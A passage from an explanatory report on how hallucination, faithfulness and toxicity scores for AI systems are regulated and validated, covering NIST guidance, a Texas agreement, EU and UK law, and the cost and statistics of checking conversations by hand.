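Few official rules deal directly with whether a hallucination or toxicity score is valid. The closest is the Texas agreement, which requires Pieces to define any such metric in its advertising and explain how it calculated the figure. A buyer could then find out whether "severe" covers a wrong dose, a missing allergy or both.

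The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. It asks organisations to demonstrate that a system is valid and reliable, to document how far the results apply beyond the conditions in which they developed it, and to evaluate whether their metrics work. A retailer following the framework would need evidence that its faithfulness score tracks failures in its own conversations, but the framework sets no minimum true positive rate or number of labels.

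Other laws create a need for measurement without specifying how to do it. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the European Union's Digital Services Act and AI Act and Britain's Online Safety Act all impose duties that assume harmful content can be measured. Courts hold the person who uses the output responsible for it. In *Farris*, the Sixth Circuit held that lawyers must verify what they file whatever tools they use, so a product's good score would not have excused the lawyer.

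### The cost of checking and the cost of going without

Proper checks take a lot of work. Magesh and colleagues had to type each question into the legal products by hand, then read the cited cases to see whether they supported the answers. They rejected the easier option of using the tools to check their own answers. At a small company, the experts who could label conversations often also answer customers or repair the product, so labelling delays that work.

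A team that drops its generic scores to avoid false confidence may notice less. In the earlier example of a sudden fault in the retailer's search step, somebody could notice the jump in faithfulness flags the next morning. Suppose the retailer had removed the score and staff read 20 random conversations a week instead. If one conversation in ten contained an unsupported statement after the fault, staff would have a 61% chance of finding two or more such statements in the first week. Without the fault, they would find that many in only about one week in 40. But there is a 39% chance that they would find one or none in the first week after the fault, which would give them little reason to suspect it.

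Perspective's closure may soon provide a real example. Large publishers, including the *New York Times*, built it into their comment systems. If a publisher switches it off without a replacement, the false alarms will stop, but moderators will have to find abuse by reading comments or waiting for users to complain.
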